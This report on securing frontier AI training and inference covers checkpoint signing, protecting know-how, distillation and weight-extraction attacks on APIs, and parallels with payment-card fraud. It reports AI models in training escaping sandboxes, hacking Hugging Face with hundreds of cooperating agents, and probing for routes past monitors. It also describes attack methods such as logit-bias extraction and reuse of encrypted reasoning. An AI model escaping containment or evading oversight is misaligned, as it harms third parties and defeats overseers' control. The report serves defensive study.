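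Provenance shows where a program came from but not that it is safe. If an engineer adds a backdoor and a careless colleague approves it, the build service will still produce a valid record. SLSA also fits ordinary software better than AI training. A software build often takes minutes, and with some effort a second team can repeat it and compare the results. Few developers could afford to repeat a training run that takes months, and small differences in hardware arithmetic would change the weights anyway. Developers can still apply SLSA's central idea by attaching to each checkpoint a signed record of the data, code and earlier checkpoint that produced it.

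Signing a model checkpoint makes later changes to it detectable. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of a signing tool that Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped to develop. The tool calculates a hash for every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the model, another machine recalculates the hashes and refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over eight minutes, so a developer can sign every checkpoint it keeps without slowing the run much.

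If the signing key sits on the training cluster, an intruder there can alter a checkpoint and sign the altered version, so the developer should keep the key in separate hardware that signs only after checking where the request came from. Even then, a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned documents will still have a valid signature.

### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

A training pipeline also contains ideas that rivals may want to steal. RAND published a report in July 2026 on what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve models or make them cheaper to train. It cites research showing that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival that steals a year's worth of methods needs about a third as much computing power for the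 same result.

An insight may fit into a few sentences, so an egress limit can't stop an engineer from describing a training trick in conversation. The trick also exists in several places, such as code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories. Outsiders can sometimes work it out from how the finished model behaves. Even a very valuable idea can be easy to steal. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

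Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately. Stolen know-how could improve every model the thief trains later, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A small criminal group would probably have to sell the know-how to someone who has those resources.

RAND lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. The experts it consulted rated attacks through people and weak internal processes as highly feasible for every level of attacker, including amateurs. Staff also reveal information without being attacked, in conference talks and casual conversation.

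RAND proposes compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person and system holds only the part they need. Its five cumulative levels of protection correspond to the same five grades of attacker as its levels for weights. The first two consist mainly of good ordinary security and a need-to-know rule. The third adds formal labels for sensitive information, an insider threat programme, a divided network and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. A company also needs suitable security for its weights, because they can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels can differ, as in RAND's example of a company that aims for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights.

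These levels are based on the judgment of 20 experts, whom RAND consulted mainly around a workshop in May 2025. The experts rated each attack as feasible or not, and RAND converted their combined answers to a five-point scale. This is a reasonable way to sort threats, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed.

For most insights, the drawbacks of the upper levels also seem to outweigh the benefits. Strict compartments would slow research, as Thiergart fears, and some secrets lose their value within weeks because rivals discover the same thing. Compartments can also weaken integrity, since a researcher who sees only one part of the pipeline is less likely to notice that someone has changed another. The third level seems a sensible target for most of a developer's know-how, with stricter rules for the few methods that rivals are unlikely to find soon.

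### The model as a source of risk

The controls above are designed to stop human attackers. A model in training can also attack the systems around it, because developers now train models by letting them write code, use tools and browse websites. The risk is higher during training than after release because, as OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

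Security specialists had identified this gap. Experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming (testing defences by attacking them) second among the most cost-effective priorities, and the study of how AI systems might attack their own infrastructure fifth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, though the rankings came from the interviewees. The first version of the SL5 standard has no measures specifically for a misaligned model and relies on defences against states that overlap with those needed against such a model.

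In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models without their usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that they compromised four services in total. As many as 700 agents, each a copy of a model working with tools, cooperated in the attack, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the agents stole no critical data.

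Wolf also said that safety restrictions in closed commercial models blocked his team's attempts to use them to analyse the attack during the response. The team eventually switched to an open model that it could adapt and run on its own machines. Any company that might face such an attack should have a suitable model ready beforehand.

Outsiders know less about the incident than the amount of coverage suggests. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from another non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators' own account supports this criticism, since they wrote that the agents had "significantly worse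 judgment and reliability than human researchers". California has since sued OpenAI too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim the state still has to prove.

### How OpenAI restructured its training systems

According to IT之家, OpenAI concluded from the incident that a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) could not contain a highly capable model by itself. By November it had added more barriers around each sandbox. The sandboxes have few permissions and run inside virtual machines, and further boundaries divide the network and the cloud systems. OpenAI also removed services shared by several workloads and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges, so that one break-in would give access to fewer systems.

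OpenAI's biggest change was to replace live internet access with what it calls an offline world, a stored and indexed copy of web content in which models can practise browsing and using applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet, which implies that a few evaluations do. A stored copy should also help protect against poisoning, because the developer can screen it once and record its hashes, while live pages can change.

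The offline training environment failed its first serious test in September, when a model in training escaped. While training was paused, OpenAI used teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, to search for other weaknesses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had kept some outside connections for supporting services after July, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every connection that gave them limited internet access. They also found flaws in the virtual machines and unauthorised ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI patched its systems, tightened network security and told the affected vendors.

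OpenAI's summary of these tests was more reassuring. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Both accounts can be true if the agents could reach the internet but the monitors would have caught them. In that case, the isolation was weaker than the summary suggests, and safety depended heavily on how fast OpenAI could react.

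In August, OpenAI could take an hour to pause work after its monitoring flagged something. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. By November it had a system called Control Room, which stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has no off switch of its own. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, but the system stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

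OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power to continue the red-teaming, and the results now help decide whether training may continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though it accepts that AI developers can't yet match that rigour. Continuous testing is a clear improvement on a single check before launch, since every new model may be a better attacker than the last. But OpenAI tests with its own models, which may share blind spots with the models they are meant to contain.

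Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that disconnecting AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they are, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He also doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. An OpenAI security engineer made a related point in September, saying that training uses many different tools and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Adler's objection applies most strongly to a fully air-gapped network like the one in the SL5 draft. Cutting off the models and giving them a copy of the web should be much less burdensome if staff can still work remotely. OpenAI is also not quite alone, because Anthropic began to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI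 announced its change.

A model's isolation ends when OpenAI starts using it internally. Employees can then give it access to their workplace chat, code repositories, internal infrastructure and more of the internet. A model that can edit those repositories may be able to change the code that trains its successor, so the developer should apply the same review and signing requirements to the model's changes as to an engineer's.

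## Protecting the inference API

Once a developer sells access to a model, strangers can send it millions of requests a day. Some may distil the model, copying its abilities without access to its weights. Others may break into the server through flaws in the software that runs the model, and could then reach the weights. Distillation is harder to stop because the requests look much like any other customer's and the service answers them normally.

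A developer can build up protections against both in roughly this order.

| Protection | What it stops | How attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Account keys and rate limits | Anonymous use, and bulk collection through one account | Spread requests over thousands of accounts |
| Logging and detection of linked accounts | Groups of accounts that behave alike | Mix their requests with ordinary traffic |
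| Identity checks and graded access | Cheap fake accounts, and strangers using sensitive abilities | Forge documents, recruit real people, buy from resellers |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Direct collection of the model's working | Trick the model into repeating it, or reconstruct it from answers |
| Hardened and isolated servers | Intruders who exploit the serving software | Find new flaws and combine them |

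### How abilities and weights leak through answers

To distil a model, someone sends it prompts that cover the skills they want, saves the answers, and trains a student model to produce the same answers one token at a time. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* accepts such authorised uses and objects to copying that reproduces a model's abilities but not its safety measures. A distiller can also have the original model grade the student's attempts and use the scores to train the student.

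The answers used for distillation cost little compared with the research behind them. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost $240,000. The distiller still needs a pre-trained student model, chips and engineers, so distillation shortens the work of a company that already has these but wouldn't turn a small criminal group into an AI developer.

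An API can also leak part of the weights. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × internal state

W is the layer's table of weights, with one row per token and h columns. A vocabulary has far more than h tokens, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts a customer sends. A customer who collects more than h lists in one table can use standard algebra to find h, and to find W up to an unknown change of coordinates. The APIs of the time returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers used this feature to push each token into the top few, so that the API would return its probability.

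"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of Ada and Babbage, two small OpenAI models, for less than $20. The researchers also found the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. They told the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped customers from combining logit bias with log probabilities in the way the attack had. The attack did not recover the other layers, so its results were not enough to run a stolen model. But it showed that ordinary customers could steal real weights for little money, and that providers could respond by withholding numerical detail that few customers needed.

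### Why rate limits fail against thousands of accounts

API keys tie each request to an account, and rate limits cap how much each account can use. Together they stop one customer from collecting answers in bulk. They also limit the damage from a stolen key, though the contractors who used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview still had access for about two weeks.

Distillers get around the limits by using many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

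Later campaigns spread their requests even more thinly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models on 24 and 25 July 2026, in which over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, or about four each. It also cites a September report in which Anthropic said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A per-account limit low enough to stop that campaign would make the service useless to nearly everyone else.

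Rate limits are still worth having from the first day. They force a distiller to create, pay for and run thousands of accounts, and one group's accounts tend to share traits that can help the provider detect them.

### Finding the network behind the accounts

Anthropic found that in the February campaigns, DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

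Misuse is usually hard to detect from a single prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Many companies might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. A provider therefore has to keep logs and compare accounts, because a filter that examines one request at a time will miss the pattern.

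In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They recommend that AI companies detect suspicious accounts and behaviour, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers.

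Sharing information between providers is important because the accused companies divide their requests among several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Many buy access through proxy services called transfer stations, which hide where requests come from. According to Anthropic, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If a provider bans accounts one at a time, new ones replace them, so it needs to identify and ban the whole network.

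Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs in CISA's advisory, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, and sudden changes in identifying details. A careful distiller can add pauses and increase its use gradually, but then it collects less from each account.

The advisory's details should be treated with some caution. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have merged several periods, since DeepSeek kept updating V3. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had released that model's weights publicly.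 These errors make the advisory unreliable on which models were used to train which others, but they don't refute its main accusation, which fits what Anthropic and OpenAI saw on their own systems.

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, and the pace rose noticeably in the summer, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. These figures show that the problem is large, but they don't measure how much data the distillers obtained before the bans.

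IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports a more useful measure from Anthropic, which claims that, on early evidence, new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic also says it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. The article relays anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Nobody has published evidence for that move, but it would be a sensible response. If it happened, Anthropic's safeguards protected Claude but reduced distillation overall by much less.

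### Identity checks and access by degrees

A provider can make fake accounts more expensive by asking customers to prove who they are. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often.

Sellers in the proxy market have found ways around these checks. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes intermediaries who generate fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person verification. Professors, students, software developers and hobbyists who can't otherwise use American models also buy from these sellers, so a fraudulent account doesn't always belong to a distiller. Strict checks also burden honest customers, so providers have reason to save the strictest for their models' most dangerous abilities.

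OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers of model access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red gives more specialised users models trained to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI requires identity verification, account security, monitoring and legal attestations.

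The models available through the two tiers differ greatly. In an internal OpenAI test of sensitive requests, such as ways to bypass a login system, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. Because Blue access made so little difference, OpenAI can concentrate its closest checks on Red. OpenAI was even more cautious with its next model, GPT-6 Cyber, and first offered it only to selected Red customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

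Graded access mainly stops people from directly using a model for harm. It is weaker against distillation, because a student model can learn useful skills from harmless answers, so the distiller may never need to ask for anything the provider would refuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many ordinary coding and defensive security answers may also get better at attacks.

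### Hiding the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are valuable to a distiller because they show how the model reached its answer, including ideas it tried and dropped. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the full text and show customers a summary at most.

The model may still need its earlier reasoning when the customer sends the next message. To avoid storing it, the providers encrypted the reasoning and gave it to the customer's software, which returned it with the next request. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that, at all three companies, the encrypted blocks also worked in other conversations, in other customers' accounts and with many of the provider's other models. Without breaking the encryption, an attacker could pass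 a strong model's reasoning to a weaker, less guarded model and get that model to write out the text.

To check whether the recovered text was genuine, the researchers compared its length with the reasoning length the provider reported for 120 programming problems. The lengths matched closely in most cases. This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers never saw the original text. They told the companies about the attacks and afterwards could no longer carry them out.

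Some of the operators in the July campaign against OpenAI used a similar method. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that a single actor was behind all the activity.

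OpenAI tightened the design further in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November. These models' reasoning is tied to the conversation that produced it, so if someone edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can't read the reasoning. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check inputs and outputs. The output checks include data that a model passes to other tools, which might otherwise leak the reasoning.

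OpenAI tested the combined defences by having six AI models attack them and adapt to the responses. According to IT之家, the attackers could use the service but not see its internal workings. When they tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the average fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

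A distiller would choose the attack that still works best, so the higher of the new success rates matters more than the lower one, which gets more attention. The best success rate fell from 54.0% against the older model to 0.9%, a factor of 60. If real attackers did as well as the test models and each success gave them one reasoning trace, they would need about 11 million attempts to collect 100,000 traces, compared with about 185,000 against the older model. Eleven million attempts would be much harder to hide from a provider that looks for linked accounts.

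OpenAI designed and ran the test, and no outside group has repeated it. The attackers were AI models, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks by a skilled human team that spends months on a new method. The test compared two complete systems, so it does not show which defence made the difference. It also covers only the kinds of attack that OpenAI thought to include, and it was outsiders who found the original flaw in the encrypted blocks. Still, the drop is so large that the protections very probably work against the known attacks.

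How well hiding a model's reasoning protects against copying depends on how much that reasoning helps someone train a copy. OpenAI tested this by training two student models, both from the same pre-trained model, on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on what a customer normally sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. After the first stage of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training by reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students had the most computing power tested for answering, and it did worse when they had less.

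OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber abilities. The result supports this only weakly, because more training removed much of the advantage of having the exact reasoning, and anyone serious about distilling the model would train more. OpenAI also measured how much the exact reasoning adds to ordinary outputs, but not how much a student model learns from ordinary outputs alone, which might be more.

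Distillers can also generate a substitute for the hidden reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) presents models that write detailed reasoning that could lead from a question to its answer, using a summary if one is available. Student models trained on this artificial reasoning did better in mathematics, science and coding than those trained on the answers and summaries alone. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it if the provider still sells good answers.

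### Protecting the server

The serving software receives requests, groups them to keep the accelerators busy, runs the model and returns the answers. It is complicated, and developers change it often to make it faster. An intruder who takes control of it can use the model without limits, read customers' prompts and alter the answers. The intruder may also be able to copy the weights, although egress limits and inference verification would slow this down.

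In August 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported flaws of this kind in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a widely used program for running models. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory. An attacker without an account could give that name to another feature of the server, read and write to that memory, and then take over the machine. NVIDIA issued a fix, but each company that ran the program had to install it.

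The main defence is to put as little software as possible between the internet and the weights. A gateway on a separate machine can check the customer's key, reject malformed requests and pass on only the text and a few settings. The machine with the weights accepts connections only from the gateway and can't open connections to the internet. An attacker who breaks into the gateway still has to get through a narrow interface to reach the model. This setup adds a small delay to each request, and engineers can no longer work directly on the live machine.

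Many services also let a model run code for the customer, such as a script that analyses a spreadsheet. The provider runs this code in a sandbox, but sandboxes can fail. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's tests of its own systems, agents combined several flaws to escape virtual environments and run code on the host computers. It is safer to run customers' code on machines that hold no weights, so that an escape does not expose them.

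API operators will also have to patch faster. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that most servers run. They also used it, with other models, to show that a critical flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing web data, could let an attacker run code in affected programs. OpenAI limits who can use the model, but similar abilities will probably spread, and criminals will then need less time to turn a published fix into an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it.

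Deep isolation takes longest to build, but the basic work of securing the server shouldn't wait for the protections against distillation, because the loss of weights is permanent.

### What honest customers and researchers lose

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off for AI companies between preventing misuse and making their products easy to use. Detection systems make mistakes, and distillers are rare among customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers. If its detector catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand, it will flag 18,000 distillers' accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged accounts will belong to honest customers.

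OpenAI similarly warned that Astra's safeguards against cyber misuse may mistake legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, for misuse or unauthorised behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops. A company that has built a product on the API could then face an outage it can't explain to its customers.

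This problem is worse if providers follow the agencies' advice to alter answers. The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or an inconsistent style, or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. An innocent customer who loses access will complain, and the provider can correct the mistake, but one who is secretly switched to a weaker model won't know to complain and may rely on its answers. To detect such measures, the accused companies already test the quality of what they collect. There was also little evidence that altering answers works, since *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) described the existing defences as "fragmented and unevaluated". Providers should probably suspend suspicious accounts openly and alter answers only when they have confirmed that an account belongs to a distiller.

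Detecting linked accounts also reduces customers' privacy somewhat. The provider has to keep and compare their prompts, payment details and network addresses, and may share some of these signals with competitors and governments. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers by examining request metadata. A provider could identify many innocent users in the same way. It can reduce this risk by deleting old logs, limiting which staff can read prompts, and sharing signs of an attack instead of customers' text. But deleting logs too soon would hide slow campaigns, so the retention period has to balance privacy against detection.

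Hidden reasoning caused a less obvious privacy problem. Developers often publish records of their sessions with AI models, and these records included the models' reasoning in encrypted blocks that the developers couldn't read. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public collections and found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. Some developers had removed secrets from the visible text but couldn't remove them from the reasoning.

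Withholding a model's full reasoning also deprives outside researchers of evidence. Someone who wants to know whether a model noticed that it was being tested, or considered deceiving its user, learns more from the full reasoning than from the provider's summary, which can leave out the passage that matters. Providers could give approved researchers the full text under the same kind of checks that OpenAI uses for Daybreak, which would expose it to far fewer people than selling it to everyone.

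### Theft or ordinary competition

The US government treats large-scale distillation as theft. In an April memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that China's military and security services already use models from DeepSeek and other developers, so better copies would strengthen both. Export controls are supposed to preserve an American lead by denying China advanced chips, but Anthropic argues that a company can narrow that lead by copying American models.

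China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports, and Moonshot has denied building Kimi K3 by distillation. Even if the accusations are true, the practice is arguably legitimate. Distillers pay for many of the answers, and companies have always bought rivals' products to learn from them. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* compares a distiller to a restaurant owner who orders a famous dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe. He uses the comparison to explain the attack, but it also supports the defence, because cooks are allowed to do this. American trade secret law also permits people to take apart a product they obtained honestly. AI developers themselves trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking.

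IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by whether the user intends to extract a model's abilities in breach of the provider's terms of service. A security team can work with this definition, but it is a weak basis for calling something theft, because the provider writes the terms. OpenAI's terms, for example, generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. If any breach of such a rule counted as theft, providers would have great power over their competitors. So far, the accusations are mainly about broken service agreements, and no court has confirmed them.

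The methods used to obtain a model's answers are much harder to defend than training another model on them. Using forged identity documents is fraud whatever the buyer does with the answers, and decoding another customer's hidden reasoning intrudes on that customer's data. A company that bought answers openly under its own name and trained a model on them would have broken a contract, and the provider could close its account or sue.

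The size of the benefit is also disputed. The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Just Security, another publication on national security law, points out that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model, and that the gain probably varies with the skill copied and the company copying it. The agencies' claim therefore goes beyond the public evidence, which consists mostly of counts of accounts and requests.

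The safety argument for stopping distillation is that a student model may learn to find software flaws without learning to refuse criminals, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use it. The danger would be the same no matter who owned the API's answers, even if the developer had paid full price and had permission.

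## How payment cards were hardened in phases

Distillers blocked by one AI developer can turn to another. For decades, payment companies have watched criminals move to weaker targets, and they have detailed figures on it. Since the early 2000s, they have put chips in cards to make them hard to copy, added identity checks to online payments in Europe, and set a security standard for businesses that handle card data. Each of these three large upgrades came with a deadline and left some payments or firms with weaker protection for years.

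### How a chip stops a copied card

A magnetic stripe gives the same data every time a terminal reads it. A criminal who hides a small reader, called a skimmer, in a cash machine can record that data and write it onto a blank card, which works in a shop like the original.

The chip in an EMV card (named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa) holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. When a customer pays, the terminal sends the chip details of the purchase, and the chip uses its key to calculate a code for that purchase alone. The bank that issued the card checks the code before it approves the payment. If a thief records the exchange, the bank won't accept the code again. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, considers it "virtually impossible" to reuse the information.

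The chip shows that the card is genuine, but a thief can use a genuine card, so many countries also require a PIN. Neither protects a purchase on a website that asks only for the numbers printed on the card. Banks also kept the stripe on chip cards so that the cards would work in older terminals, which meant criminals could still copy the stripe.

### Chip and PIN in Britain

Britain's chip and PIN scheme started on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory on 14 February 2006 in shops with the equipment, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS* (2006). APACS was the payment industry's trade association. Electronic Payments International gives these losses on UK cards, in millions of pounds.

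| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card not present (internet, phone and mail) | 150.8 | 183.2 | 212.7 | 290.5 | 328.4 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 144.3 | 169.8 |
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 89.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 54.1 |

Losses on lost and stolen cards fell by more than half, and losses on face-to-face purchases in Britain fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Counterfeit fraud fell by a quarter in the first year but by 2007 was higher than before the change. Most of the new counterfeits were used away from British chip terminals. According to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*, criminals stole card details in Britain and used copied stripes in countries that had not yet adopted chips. Fraud abroad made up 39% of all losses in 2007. British banks could do little about this because their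 customers still needed the stripe abroad.

Card-not-present fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reported that APACS blamed the success of chip and PIN for forcing criminals online. But British web shopping also grew from £3.5 billion in 2000 to £34 billion in 2007, according to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*, so these losses would have grown even if criminals had not shifted to online fraud.

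APACS's figures allow a rough estimate of how much fraud the chip displaced to card-not-present transactions. Finextra reports that card-not-present losses rose by 122% between 2001 and 2006, which puts them at about £96 million in 2001. Losses grew by about 16% a year from 2001 to 2004 and about 21% a year from 2004 to 2008. Had the earlier growth continued, they would have reached about £276 million in 2008 instead of £328 million. On this estimate, the chip accounts for about £50 million of the £178 million increase after 2004. The estimate is crude because nobody knows how online fraud would have grown without the chip, but it suggests that the chip displaced some fraud, though much less than the full increase.

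Total losses fell slightly as a share of card turnover, from 0.14% in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*. Britain's upgrade therefore seems to have reduced fraud overall, even though some of it moved online and abroad.

### Who pays for a copied card

The United States changed much later. In 2015 only 2% of its in-person card payments used a chip, compared with 97% in Europe, according to the Federal Reserve. Some governments had ordered the change, but in the United States the card networks led it by changing their own rules. In 2011 and 2012 they announced a liability shift that would start on 1 October 2015, which gave banks and shops at least three years to prepare. EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* stresses that the shift was not a mandate. A shop could keep its old terminal without a penalty, but it might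 have to pay for the fraud.

Suppose a criminal copies the magnetic stripe of a chip card and uses the copy to buy a $400 phone in a shop that can read only stripes. Before the liability shift, the bank that issued the card refunded its customer and lost $400. After the shift, the bank can reclaim the money through the shop's bank, so the shop loses $400. The shift changes who bears the loss only when the card has a chip and the shop can't read it.

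| Customer's genuine card | Shop's terminal | Who pays before the shift | Who pays after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Card's bank | Card's bank |
| Stripe only | Chip | Card's bank | Card's bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Card's bank | Shop |
| Chip | Chip | Card's bank | Card's bank |

The rule gave both banks and shops a reason to upgrade. A bank that issued chip cards could pass losses on to shops with old terminals, and a shop could avoid those losses by buying a chip terminal. If the terminal cost $500 and the shop expected $300 of counterfeit fraud a year, it would pay for itself in 20 months, whereas before the shift it would have saved the shop nothing.

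Visa (2019) counted 392,000 US locations that accepted chips in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. However, PaymentsJournal noted that some shops that wanted to upgrade were still waiting after the deadline to get their terminals enabled and certified, and were paying for fraud in the meantime. Visa softened the rule in 2016, so that until April 2018 banks could not reclaim counterfeit losses on purchases under $25, or on more than ten purchases per card. Visa expected this to remove 40% of the claims against merchants but only 15% of their counterfeit losses, according to The Fraud Practice's *Visa and American Express Temporarily Ease EMV Chargeback Liability for Merchants*. The change therefore helped shops while keeping most of their incentive to upgrade.

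### How far US counterfeit fraud fell

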